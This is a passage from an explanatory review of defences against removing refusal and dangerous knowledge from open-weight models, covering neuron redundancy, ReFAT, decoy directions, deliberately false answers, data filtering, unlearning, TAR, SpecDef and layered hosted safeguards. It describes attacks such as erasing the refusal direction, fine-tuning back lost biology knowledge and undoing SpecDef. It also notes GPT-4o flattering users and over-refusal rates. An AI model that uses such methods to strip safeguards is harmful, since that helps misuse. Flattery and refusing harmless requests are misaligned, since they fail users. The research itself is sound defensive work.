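| Llama 3.2 3B | 176 | 22 | 20 | 7 |
| Gemma 7B | 62 | 23 | 23 | 11 |
| Phi-4 14B | 273 | 128 | 69 | 3 |

Across nine text models, between 3 and 37 harmful replies remained. The method did much less for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which also reads images. On prompts with unsafe images, harmful replies fell only from 243 to 231.

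The text models stayed useful. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 59.2% to 62.6% on ARC science questions and from 73.6% to 80.7% on GSM8K mathematics problems, perhaps because the harmless part of the training data consisted of reasoning questions. After the attack, the model still scored 61.3% and 81.8% and answered every harmless test prompt, so it wasn't refusing merely because the attack had broken it. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, wrongful refusals rose from 4.0% to 4.8%.

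A low count of harmful replies can mislead without such checks. With only 1,000 neurons masked, the attack produced no harmful replies, but the model answered just 32.5% of harmless prompts.

### How much of the gain is redundancy?

Most of the improvement seems to come from plain fine-tuning. The team also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the same data without the mask and dropout, and with only one of the two. These versions gave between 21 and 38 harmful replies, so plain fine-tuning achieved at least 241 of the full method's reduction of 270. Using the mask and dropout together reduced harmful replies further, but by much less than the fall from 279 to 9 suggests.

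The comparison with SafeNeuron needs the same caution. The SafeNeuron model gave 183 harmful replies, far more than the model given plain fine-tuning, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in training data or objective, and only some of it from how each method treats safety neurons. The comparison is also not an independent test of SafeNeuron, because the two papers share an author.

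Better evidence that refusal has spread comes from tests in which an attacker repeatedly found and removed the neurons that mattered most. Damaging refusals to a set level took the removal of 183 neurons in the original Qwen2.5-7B and 8,004 in the retrained version. In a separate test, harmful replies rose only to 39 after three rounds had removed 10,191 neurons. But Xie and colleagues did not report these tests for the plainly fine-tuned model, so we can't tell how much of this resistance came from the mask and dropout.

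No outside group appears to have repeated the experiments, but others have had success with closely related designs. *Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) switches off safety neurons only while the model trains on harmful requests, and trains it to copy the original model's answers to harmless ones. Across ten model configurations, the number of successful attacks out of 313 fell from between 80 and 279 to between 1 and 44. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) removes the neurons gradually, because a model that loses them all at once has little safe behaviour left to build on. *NeuronGuard* (2026) identifies the dominant neurons again at regular intervals, because the initial list goes out of date as the weights change.

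### One direction, many neurons

Xie and colleagues also tried three attacks not used in training. Two choose neurons or weights by other criteria, and the third erases the refusal direction.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B, original | Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | Llama 3.2 3B, original | Llama 3.2 3B, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal guided by gradients | 238 | 9 | 305 | 15 |
| Removal guided by weights and activations | 87 | 4 | 303 | 9 |
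| Erasing the refusal direction | 299 | 289 | 133 | 17 |

The first two rows are slightly less independent than they look, because the team cites its results on these attacks as a reason for choosing to mask 8,000 neurons. The third row is the most informative. On Qwen2.5-7B, the method gave almost no protection against the attack that Arditi and colleagues described two years earlier.

A likely explanation is that the new neurons still write their results along much the same direction, so thousands of neurons can contribute to refusal and still share one point of failure. Llama's much better result shows that this doesn't have to happen, and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko report that erasing the direction became substantially less effective on their models too. Testing whether a model's refusals still share a direction requires attacking that direction, because counting neurons doesn't reveal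 it.

### Training without the refusal direction

An earlier method targets the direction itself. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, or ReFAT, erase the refusal direction during part of the training and reward the model for refusing anyway. If p is the share of harmful examples on which they erase it, the loss is

− p × log P(refusal, direction erased)
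− (1 − p) × log P(refusal, activations intact)
− log P(helpful answer to a harmless request)

The direction moves as the weights change, so they recompute it every four training steps.

The special training reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded when an attacker erased the direction, from 53.3% to 10.4% on Llama 3 8B, from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral 7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma 7B. General knowledge scores changed by less than one percentage point. Ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered the success rates less, to 50.8%, 70.0% and 44.2%.

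ReFAT also made the models more resistant to most of the prompt-based attacks that Yu and colleagues tried. They had found that such attacks work largely by weakening the refusal direction, and that restoring it made the attacks fail. The attacks that still succeeded against the trained Llama often involved languages or dialects unlike those in the instructions used to compute the direction.

ReFAT is the only design here for which an outside test is available. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, compared several defences on Llama 3 8B, including their own, which goes by the initials DDO. They used three kinds of attacker, none of whom retrained the model:

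| Attacker | Success, undefended | Success against ReFAT | Success against DDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erases one estimated direction | 85.1% | 4.4% | 1.8% |
| Searches automatically for effective weight edits | 88.7% | 85.3% | 18.0% |
| Keeps re-estimating and erasing directions (worst case) | Not reported | 60% | 65% |

The first row supports Yu and colleagues' main finding. The second shows that ReFAT gave almost no protection against an attacker who changed the weights in a less predictable way. The outside test also found a side effect that the original test missed. ReFAT's Llama answered only 60.4% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 97.6% in Yu and colleagues' own test, though the two tests may have used different versions of the model. Muhamed and colleagues have a rival method to promote, but their comparison is more credible because their own defence did slightly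 worse than ReFAT in the last row.

ReFAT's effectiveness also varied between models. Muhamed and colleagues used it to train five more models, trying a few settings for each. An attacker who erased one direction then succeeded 0% of the time on Yi-1.5-9B but 57.6% of the time on Mistral 7B.

### Misleading the attacker's measurement

DDO leaves the refusal mechanism in place and tries to hide it from attackers, who usually estimate the refusal direction by comparing average activations. It rewrites a few little-used neurons so that harmful requests also produce a strong signal at right angles to the refusal direction. This decoy dominates the comparison, so attackers erase the decoy direction instead of the refusal direction.

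The team adjusts the decoys to meet four goals at once:

- the model refuses harmful requests;
- its answers to harmless requests stay close to the original model's;
- its output stays the same after a simulated attacker estimates a direction and erases it;
- its first word already belongs to a refusal, so that it doesn't begin to comply and then change course.

The third goal is what makes the decoys work. Decoys pointing in random perpendicular directions lowered the attacker's success only from 85.1% to 72.3%.

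Muhamed and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the attacker's direction can overlap with the real one. Under idealised conditions,

overlap ≤ refusal signal in the comparison / (decoy strength − strength of everything else in the comparison)

Overlap here means the absolute value of cosine similarity. If the refusal signal has strength 1, everything else together has strength 2, and the decoy has strength 12, the overlap is at most 0.1. This bound applies only to one fixed comparison. After each removal, the attacker can make a new comparison in which the old decoy no longer dominates, and the 65% in the table is the result of repeating this process.

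One optimisation run takes about two minutes on a single processor. Across six model families, DDO kept the simplest attack's success rate below 10%. Llama 3 8B's score on a general knowledge test fell from 68.1% to 66.8%. Muhamed and colleagues describe DDO as "a cost-raising hardening layer", not a complete guarantee. There seem to be no independent tests of it yet.

They assume that the attacker can't get the model as it was before DDO. This fits a developer who applies DDO before the first release. It fits less well with their suggestion that hosting platforms could apply DDO to the modified models that users upload, because an attacker can often download the untreated model elsewhere.

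### Wrong answers in place of refusals

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusals, so its defence aims to make the answers worthless. A defended model refuses as usual, but once someone removes its refusals, it gives fluent, confident answers in which some critical detail is false.

Training alternates between two states of the same model. With refusal suppressed by a simulated attack, the model learns to produce false answers. With its activations intact, it learns to keep refusing harmful requests and to answer harmless ones like the original:

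loss = loss on false answers (refusal suppressed) + loss on refusals (intact) + 2 × change in harmless answers (intact)

In a second stage, Russinovich attacks the model, collects its answers and trains it to prefer the flawed ones to the usable ones.

An experiment with a harmless marker phrase shows that a model can learn behaviour that depends on its own state in this way. A model that learned the phrase under simulated attack produced it in 0.55% of replies before a real attack and 99.98% afterwards. A model that learned it in the ordinary way produced it in 78.31% of replies before the attack and 0.14% afterwards.

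Russinovich tested eight models on chemical and biological requests, and seven met the criteria he had set in advance. After an attack on those seven, an automated judge found that 51% to 90% of answers contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail. This was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defence. In a sample, a human expert confirmed 85.7% of the judge's findings of fatal flaws, but also found flaws in many answers the judge had passed. Correcting for the expert's verdicts roughly halved the estimated benefit.

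The defence still lets some correct answers through, so an attacker can sample many times and try to assemble a correct procedure from them. In tests with only 24 prompts per model, this recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of prompts on Qwen3-14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. On Qwen3.5-27B, the defence mostly increases the number of samples an attacker needs.

False answers also carry risks, because a procedure that fails isn't necessarily safe. In Russinovich's audit, 6.9% of the defended models' outputs were judged potentially more hazardous than a correct answer, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. People who innocently download a stripped copy could receive confident falsehoods without knowing why. Russinovich hasn't released a defended model, so for now outsiders have to train one themselves before they can attack it. The defence also only suits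 new models, because an attacker who can find the undefended original has no reason to strip the defended version.

### Is a higher cost enough?

One objection to all these designs is that they leave the dangerous capability in the weights. Redundancy then makes refusal harder to remove, but an attacker who removes it still gets the same capability.

Retraining makes this objection especially strong. Hossain and colleagues found that retraining defeated every model they tested, including ones with other defences. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko explicitly exclude it, as do Muhamed and colleagues. Ying and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't retrain, and neither Xie and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues report a test of it. The results from these last five groups therefore don't show whether refusal survives retraining.

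*Fool's Gold* is the exception, because Russinovich retrained one attacked model, Qwen3-14B. Training that rewarded compliance without checking accuracy left 53% to 65% of its answers fatally flawed. Fine-tuning on another model's answers damaged the defence far more, reducing fatal flaws from 83.4% to 29.5% and raising the share of critical details that were correct from 16% to 38%. That is still below the 53% for an attacked model that never had the defence. But an undefended model given the same fine-tuning also ended at 38%, so the new data, not the defence, seems to have set the limit.

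Defenders of these methods reply that most attackers won't make that much effort. Muhamed and colleagues argue that people who strip refusal from open models mostly run public tools that need no training, and that making those tools fail would stop many of them. The defences also take developers little time to apply. DDO takes minutes, and *Fool's Gold* took about 30 hours on one of the larger models. On this view, the defences are worth using even if a patient attacker could still get past them.

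The comparison with a safe fails because one person can remove a model's refusal and share copies of the result. Muhamed and colleagues cite an audit that found more than 8,600 modified models online, with tens of millions of downloads in total, or well over a thousand each on average. Making refusal harder to remove therefore protects the public permanently only if it deters everyone able and willing to share a modified model. Otherwise it delays the first good copy, which according to Russinovich now appears within days for popular models without such defences.

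False answers would create work for the people who download a stripped model, not just for the person who stripped it. Anyone who downloads a stripped copy of a *Fool's Gold* model still has to check each answer, unless whoever uploaded it has also repaired it. The people who lack the expertise to check are probably those a dangerous model would help most.

Redundancy could do more than delay attackers if removing refusal also ruined the model. Ying and colleagues saw a hint of this in a defended Qwen2.5-3B. Deleting 10% of the candidate neurons made every reply unusable, and attacks succeeded less than 6% of the time at every deletion level they tried. An attacker who can only delete parts may then be unable to get a model that complies with harmful requests and still gives useful answers. Retraining avoids this trade-off because it can adjust many weights slightly and leave the model's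 abilities in place.

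## Can dangerous knowledge be kept out of a model or made hard to restore?

Making refusal harder to remove leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights. A developer could instead try to keep that knowledge out during training or remove it permanently before release. An attacker who suppressed refusal would then get answers that lack the dangerous knowledge.

Without the dangerous knowledge, the toy model with three numbers would lack the two that determine its answer, so lowering the refusal score would not make it give the dangerous answer. The attacker has to supply the missing knowledge by training the model on it or putting it in the prompt.

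### Filtering biology out of the training text

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to continue text from an enormous collection. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text on dangerous biology from that collection would leave a model lastingly ignorant of the subject. Their motive, according to EleutherAI's blog post of the same name, was that suppressing knowledge after training is a plausible safeguard only when users reach the model through interfaces that the developer monitors.

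The team's filter has two stages. The first searches pretraining documents for terms that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on biology that could be misused. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that reads the remaining documents and estimates whether they contain the unwanted knowledge. It is needed because a word list alone can't distinguish a laboratory protocol from a public health leaflet.

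The filtering classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 data-centre processors.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The baseline model was trained on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, the team removed every document that the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of the main collection and 9.4% of a smaller, higher-quality collection used at the end of training. The "weak filter" model differed only in that final collection, where the team used the classifier to make the final decision and removed about 5% of documents. For most of their training, both filtered models therefore used data filtered by the word list alone, which must have removed many harmless documents along with the harmful ones. The team preferred that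 to letting harmful documents through.

### What the filtered models knew

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions on biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon maker would need. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, so O'Brien and colleagues used two stricter versions. One dropped the questions that three other models had all guessed correctly from the answer options alone, which left 868. The other had 1,076 questions and scored each answer separately, so that the model could not compare the options.

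On the first version, the filtered models scored below the baseline but above models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful text. On the second, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on tests of general knowledge, school and college biology, and common sense.

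The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had filtered out. The filtered models learned some of it, but after 10,000 weight updates they were still well below the unfiltered baseline. The team reports that this is more than ten times the resistance of the best earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models no dangerous biology.

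The team also had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false content and mixed the results into the last stage of training, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This failed. The false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because they taught the models enough about the subject to guess better. Russinovich's *Fool's Gold* later had more success with falsehoods, but it trained the model to produce them only when its refusal was suppressed.

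The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for little money. They think good training data may be the real obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and those are harmless stand-ins, so a dangerous collection might require rarer expertise. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much such data an attacker would need. As with refusal, only the first attacker has to pay, because they can share the dataset or the retrained model.

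### When the answer is in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous knowledge if someone supplies it in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues produced 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract, but models with circuit breaking did not, so the two methods protect against different attacks. No model, including those that combined both methods, withstood an attacker who fine-tuned it and also supplied the text.

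How serious this is depends on what the attacker already has. The team points out that someone who can find the right paper could simply read it, and so gains little from a model that repeats it. But a model can also search, select and combine sources, which is what a novice finds hard. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so a model without background knowledge may also be a worse researcher. They know of no direct test of this in large models. (Casper and O'Brien led both papers, so the second is not an outside verdict on the first.)

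The same weakness can be useful in a hosted model. The operator could filter the dangerous material out of the training data, keep it in a separate database, and let the model retrieve it only in conversations with trusted users.

### Half the biology was not little enough

OpenAI's gpt-oss seems at first to be a counterexample to the claim that filtering training data limits dangerous knowledge. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI filtered hazardous content from the pretraining data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They expected gpt-oss to do worse in biology than o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained without the same cut. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did not do worse.

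This is weak evidence against filtering as O'Brien and colleagues practised it. The comparison mostly tests the effect of halving the biology data, and if 40 documents explain a technique, deleting 20 at random leaves 20 that still explain it. The two models were also developed separately, so they may differ in other ways that affect their performance on biology. Wallace and colleagues also see some reason for hope, because if doubling the biology data made so little difference, an attacker might not gain much quickly by putting the missing half back.

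The word "filtered" in a model's documentation gives little information about what was removed. Casper and colleagues complain that developers often don't publish how much data they removed, which makes results hard to compare. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does specify that its filters covered duplicates, sexual content and personal data. It leaves filters for individual harms to future work, so any gaps in Beam's knowledge of dangerous subjects would be accidental.

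How well filtering works also depends on what is removed. Other researchers have filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of pretraining data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities. A fact about a virus is specific and appears in few documents, so removing those documents removes the fact. Rudeness, or willingness to go along with a bad request, doesn't depend on any particular fact, and a model can learn it from almost any text. The model may even need examples of bad behaviour to learn what to avoid. The team presents this explanation as a conjecture, and it fits the results so far.

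Very narrow topics also seem difficult to filter out. Casper and colleagues interpret existing studies as suggesting that filters work better when they remove a whole scientific domain than when they target a niche within it. This may be because a model can infer some of the missing information from the rest of the domain.

### Does filtering hold up in larger models?

A larger model learns more from each example, so a few documents that slip through could matter more. But a larger model can also lose more when data is missing.

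*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) measured the trend on models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small don't have dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping biology. They compared dropping whole documents with hiding individual tokens. Hiding tokens targets medical passages in texts about other subjects. Models can learn a surprising amount from such passages. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from scattered phrases in English web pages.

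Their measure converts lost knowledge into lost computation. Take a filtered model's loss on medical text, and ask how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well:

slowdown = computation spent on the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token filtering. Both grew with model size. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams.

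Restoring medical ability to the 1.8-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after RMU, a leading method for removing knowledge from a finished model. After document filtering, the method used in *Deep Ignorance*, it took only 1.5 times as much as after RMU. The two studies differ in subject, model size, comparison method and measure of success, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance* can't be assumed to hold in other settings. Larger models also recovered with less retraining relative to their original training, whichever safeguard they had.

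Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. The token-filtered model could, and it refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did after the same refusal training. The document-filtered model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtered model may have learned only to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, since it was poor at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another.

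There seem to be no published controlled tests on language models larger than 6.9 billion parameters, about a seventieth the size of Beam. The closest case is gpt-oss, at 117 billion parameters, but its filter was too mild to settle the question.

Developers of biological models, which work on genetic or protein sequences instead of text, already rely on filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Evo 2, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The paper treats whether the encouraging results from language models carry over as an open question, and measures how much computation is needed to restore the lost ability in protein models of several sizes.

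### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, which costs many millions of dollars for a large model. Unlearning is meant to achieve the same result afterwards, by fine-tuning a finished model until it no longer shows the knowledge.

During training, RMU, the method Rathi and Radford used for comparison, pushes the model's activations towards a random vector when the model reads text on the unwanted subject, so that later layers receive noise. When the model reads other text, RMU holds the activations where they were. Circuit breaking is similar, but pushes the harmful activations to a right angle with their original direction.

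Circuit breaking and pruning both interrupt the use of knowledge, but there is good evidence that the knowledge itself survives. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles about unrelated subjects restored the virology knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed, and those articles could not have taught the model virology. Similarly, the pruned models of Orgad and colleagues regained much of their ability to write harmful answers from 30 examples, too few to teach that ability from scratch.

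The speed of relearning is another clue to whether knowledge is absent or hidden. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned a model that had undergone RMU, its loss on medical text dropped steeply almost at once, although it had started far higher than that of the filtered models. The filtered models improved gradually, as expected of models learning the material for the first time. A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge therefore isn't enough to tell the two cases apart, and testers have to try to restore the knowledge.

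### Training against a simulated attacker

If fine-tuning restores the knowledge, a developer can try to train the model so that fine-tuning works poorly on it. The best-known attempt, TAR (Tamirisa et al., 2024), nests one training process inside another.

The inner loop plays the attacker. It takes the current weights and fine-tunes a temporary copy on harmful material for a number of steps. The outer loop plays the defender. It measures how well the attacked copy performs on the harmful task, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In simplified form, the outer loop minimises

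loss on ordinary text (original weights) + λ × attacker's success (weights after the simulated attack)

where λ sets how much ordinary performance the developer will give up for resistance.

Suppose two versions of a model both score 25% on the dangerous questions, the score expected from guessing. After the simulated attack, the first scores 60% and the second 30%. Ordinary unlearning doesn't distinguish between them because it uses only the score before the attack. TAR penalises the first version for its higher score after the attack and moves the weights towards the second.

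The method is limited by the attacks it simulates. A real attacker can train for longer or in a different way, and Casper and colleagues note that methods of this type have each used only a narrow class of attacks in training. Every step of the outer loop also requires a full simulated attack. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it required a lot of computation and was delicate, and because earlier testers had found that it damaged unrelated abilities. Hossain and colleagues saw similar damage when they tested a TAR model.

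### Thousands of examples, dozens of steps

Papers that propose defences against restoring dangerous knowledge to a model often report that the defences survive training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other teams attacked these defences, the most that any withstood was several hundred training steps.

Part of this gap arises because one figure counts examples and the other counts steps, each of which normally uses a batch of examples. With 16 examples per batch, 10,000 examples make 625 steps, which is not far from what the outside testers found.

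The rest of the gap comes from how thoroughly testers attack the model. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, fine-tuned defended models at several training speeds. At the slowest speed, the model defended with TAR rose only from 29% to 31% on WMDP-Bio after 510 steps, so a developer who tested only that speed could have reported complete success. At every faster speed, the model passed 60% within about 130 steps.

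The table gives the results at whichever speed was quickest for the attacker:

| Safeguard | Score before the attack | Steps to pass 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B) | 48% | 10 |
| RMU | 26% | 23 |
| TAR | 29% | 66 |
| Filtering (*Deep Ignorance*, strong filter) | 41% | 126 |

Filtering lasted longest of these, but its 126 steps are far fewer than the 10,000 that O'Brien and colleagues reported, partly because the two studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on scientific papers and tested them on questions that are hard to guess. Rosati and colleagues trained on 1,020 questions from WMDP-Bio itself and tested on the other 255, so a model could improve by learning the quirks of the test as well as the biology. The filtered model was also a different, weaker model than Llama, which may have slowed its learning. The ranking fits the other evidence,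 but 126 steps is not a reliable estimate of the training needed to restore real expertise.

### The limits of slowing an attacker down

In the same paper, Rosati and colleagues ask whether any defence of this kind could work. They treat resistance to fine-tuning as the number of training steps needed to reach a low loss on the harmful task.

Fine-tuning moves the weights downhill on a landscape in which height is the loss. What limits the speed is curvature, which is how sharply the slope changes. On a sharply curved landscape, a long step overshoots the valley and lands higher up the other side, so training has to use short ones. Call the greatest curvature L. Under simplifying assumptions, the best method that uses only the slope gets within ε of the lowest loss after about

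distance to the solution × √(2L / ε)

steps. A defender can therefore try to increase the distance or the curvature. (Trapping the attacker in a bad valley is a third idea, but such traps are rare in large networks and hard to find.) Distance offers little, because a pretrained model already lies close to good solutions for most tasks. That leaves curvature.

Suppose a loss landscape curves gently (curvature 1) in the direction the attacker wants to go and sharply (curvature L) in another. The sharp direction limits the step size to roughly 1/L, so each step removes a fraction 1/L of the remaining error in the gentle direction. Halving that error takes about 7 steps when L is 10 and about 6,900 when L is 10,000.

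The team's defence based on this principle, SpecDef, magnifies part of what a few layers compute and adds layers that cancel the magnification. The model's answers stay the same, but the loss landscape becomes far more curved. With a large enough multiplier, every attempt to retrain an unlearned Llama 3.1 8B on dangerous biology wrecked the model before it relearned the material. The defence itself changed scores on ordinary benchmarks by at most about one percentage point.

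Then they proved that it can be undone. An attacker who understands the defence can spread the magnification over a larger network. If the defender's multiplier is M, a model k times the size brings it down to

M^(1/k)

If M is one million, an attacker who triples the model's size reduces the multiplier to 100. If the defender raises M to a billion, the attacker can still reduce it to 100 by making the model 4.5 times its original size. Raising M a thousandfold therefore means the attacker needs a model 50% larger than before. In a trial on a small model, undoing the strongest version of the defense took about ten times as many parameters, but the time per training step rose only from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

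Rosati and colleagues also argue that, under standard assumptions about the network, magnifying weights is the only way to raise curvature without limit. If so, no defence that relies on raising curvature can be secure, including future ones. Such defences could still stop attackers with little skill or money and prevent accidents, such as a company removing safeguards while adapting a model to its own documents. SpecDef in its present form would not suit that company, though, because it blocks all fine-tuning, harmless or not.

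The proof is about how fast a model learns from data the attacker already has. It doesn't show how an attacker could get missing data, so it doesn't weaken the argument that filtering helps when attackers can't easily replace what was removed.

### Skills that serve both sides

Even a filter that removed all the dangerous knowledge might remove useful knowledge too. In biology the loss looks small, but O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their measures of general ability because those subjects overlap so much with the knowledge they wanted to remove. That is a fair way to check for damage elsewhere, but the finding of no visible loss doesn't cover vaccine researchers, who would probably notice the gap first. These researchers could make up for some of it by giving the model the papers they need, but an attacker would do the same.

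Harmful and useful knowledge overlap much more in cybersecurity. To repair a flaw in a program, someone has to find it and understand how an intruder could exploit it. A model that can do this for a defender has most of what an attacker wants. Casper and colleagues say it is unknown whether filtering can remove knowledge of offensive hacking while leaving knowledge of defensive security.

Filtering seems to work when the dangerous knowledge consists of precise facts in a small share of documents, so there is reason to doubt that it would work for hacking. Hacking depends partly on such facts, including descriptions of particular flaws, but also on programming, knowledge of how networks operate, and patience in working through a problem. Those abilities come from a large part of the training data, and developers compete to improve them. A filter that removed only the published attacks could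 leave a model able to work out new ones, while a filter that removed everything useful for hacking would also make the model a poor programmer.

A developer could avoid choosing between keeping and removing a dual-use ability by making two models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* mentions a pretraining technique that yields one version with the ability, for trusted users, and one without. In biology, the developer could publish the weights of the version without the ability and host the other. This helps less with hacking, because most programmers and security teams wouldn't want the version without the ability.

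## Which safeguards remain outside the model?

Data filtering and stronger refusals change the model itself. A company that runs a model for other people can also put safeguards around it that are meant to hold after the model's own signals have failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls this strategy defence in depth and says developers use it because every individual technique has limits.

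### Five layers around a hosted model

Input and output filters check individual exchanges. An input filter can stop a request before it reaches the model, and an output filter can catch a harmful reply to a request that looked harmless. Both help when the model fails to refuse. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes hard responses to an alarm, such as replacing the reply with a standard one, from soft responses, such as asking a language model to rewrite the reply without the harmful content. A soft response disrupts an innocent user less when the filter is wrong.

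Account checks establish who is asking. Filters cannot distinguish a professional from a criminal who sends the same words, but an operator that has verified a customer's employer can. Identity checks also make it harder for banned users to return.

Usage monitoring looks at many exchanges together. Someone who splits a harmful project into twenty innocent-looking questions may get each one past the filters, but the account's history still shows the whole project.

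Rate limits restrict how often an attacker can try. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the operator closes the account after 50 attempts, the chance falls to 5%. But an attacker who can open 20 accounts can still make all 1,000 attempts, so rate limits depend on checks that stop one person from opening many accounts.

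Finally, the operator can patch the system or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. This is the only layer that helps with weaknesses nobody foresaw. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which sets out an example safety argument for a hosted assistant, estimates how much risk would arise over a month or more if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. An operator can use such an estimate to decide how quickly it must be able to respond.

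### What three layers are worth

The usual picture of layered defence is a stack of Swiss cheese slices. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that an accident normally happens only if the holes in all the slices line up. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the arithmetic: if the layers fail independently,

share of attacks that pass every layer = product of the layers' miss rates

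Three independent checks that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. This gain disappears if an output filter, an account ban and a human review are all triggered by the same probe, just as it does when refusal directions share a harm-recognition step. The three safeguards then miss the same attacks, so together they still miss 10%. If only two of them depend on the probe and the third works independently, they miss 1%.

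Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂ whose misses have correlation ρ:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, both miss the same attack 1% + ρ × 9% of the time, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. That is 1% with no correlation, 5.5% with a correlation of 0.5, and 10% with perfect correlation.

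### Evidence that layers fail independently

The most direct test of independence is to run the same attacks through both layers and look only at those that got past the first. If the layers are independent, the second should miss the same share of these as it does of all the attacks.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested systems that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before they happen. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Both missed the same 5.2% of actions, about half of each judge's misses. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only 1.1%. Adding a judge from another company did not change the general pattern.

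Combining a judge with a different kind of check worked much better. A list of 174 text patterns missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions on its own and 1.3% when combined with one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. The pattern list uses no language model, so it has less in common with the judges.

A layer's accuracy when tested alone is a poor guide to how much protection it adds. Yang found that adding patterns to the list cut its miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that had previously got past both the list and all three judges. An operator choosing a second layer should therefore check how much it catches of what the first layer misses.

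Yang used a fixed set of actions, but a real attacker would look for ones that every layer misses. Even without an attacker, the pattern list's miss rate rose to 52.9% on actions from an unfamiliar field.

Alotaibi and Ahmed simulated attackers who adapt. They put seven safeguards, including two probes, around Vicuna 7B, an older and weakly protected model, and attacked the safeguards separately and together. With the strongest safeguard excluded, the best of the other six let through 65% of attacks on its own. The separate results implied that the six combined would let through 47%, but they let through 57%. That was 8 percentage points better than the best one alone, less than half the predicted gain of 18 points.

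The strongest safeguard was a separate language model trained to classify harmful text. It let through 3% of attacks by itself, and all seven safeguards together let through 2%, so nearly all the protection came from the classifier. A second simulated attacker, which used a different method and made far fewer attempts, got past the classifier 19% of the time.

Counting blocked prompts can also overstate how much a probe protects a model. On a second model, Llama 2 7B, one probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but nearly all of those 514 would have failed anyway. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend running every test on the unprotected model too.

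More layers also mean more refusals of harmless requests. Vicuna refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts on its own and 83 with all seven safeguards. Separate tests of the safeguards had predicted 60. Newer models and better safeguards would give different numbers, but an operator can find such interactions only by testing the whole system.

Showing that the safeguards very rarely all miss the same attack also requires a large test. Even if the attacks are chosen at random, about 3,000 in a row must fail to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% would succeed.

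### The same layers when the weights are public

None of the five layers is part of the weights, so none of them comes with a downloaded copy unless the user adds it:

| Layer | Failure it covers | When someone runs their own copy |
|---|---|---|
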